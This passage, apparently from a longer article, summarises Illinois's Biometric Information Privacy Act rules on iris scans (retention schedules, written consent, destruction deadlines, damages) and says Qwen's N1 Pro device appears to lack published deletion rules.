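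Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is stricter in some respects and explicitly covers iris scans. A company must publish a schedule for keeping and destroying the scans, inform the person in writing and obtain a written release, which can be electronic. It must destroy the data once the data has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. To collect iris templates lawfully in Illinois, Qwen would have to publish deletion rules, which seem to be missing for the N1 Pro.
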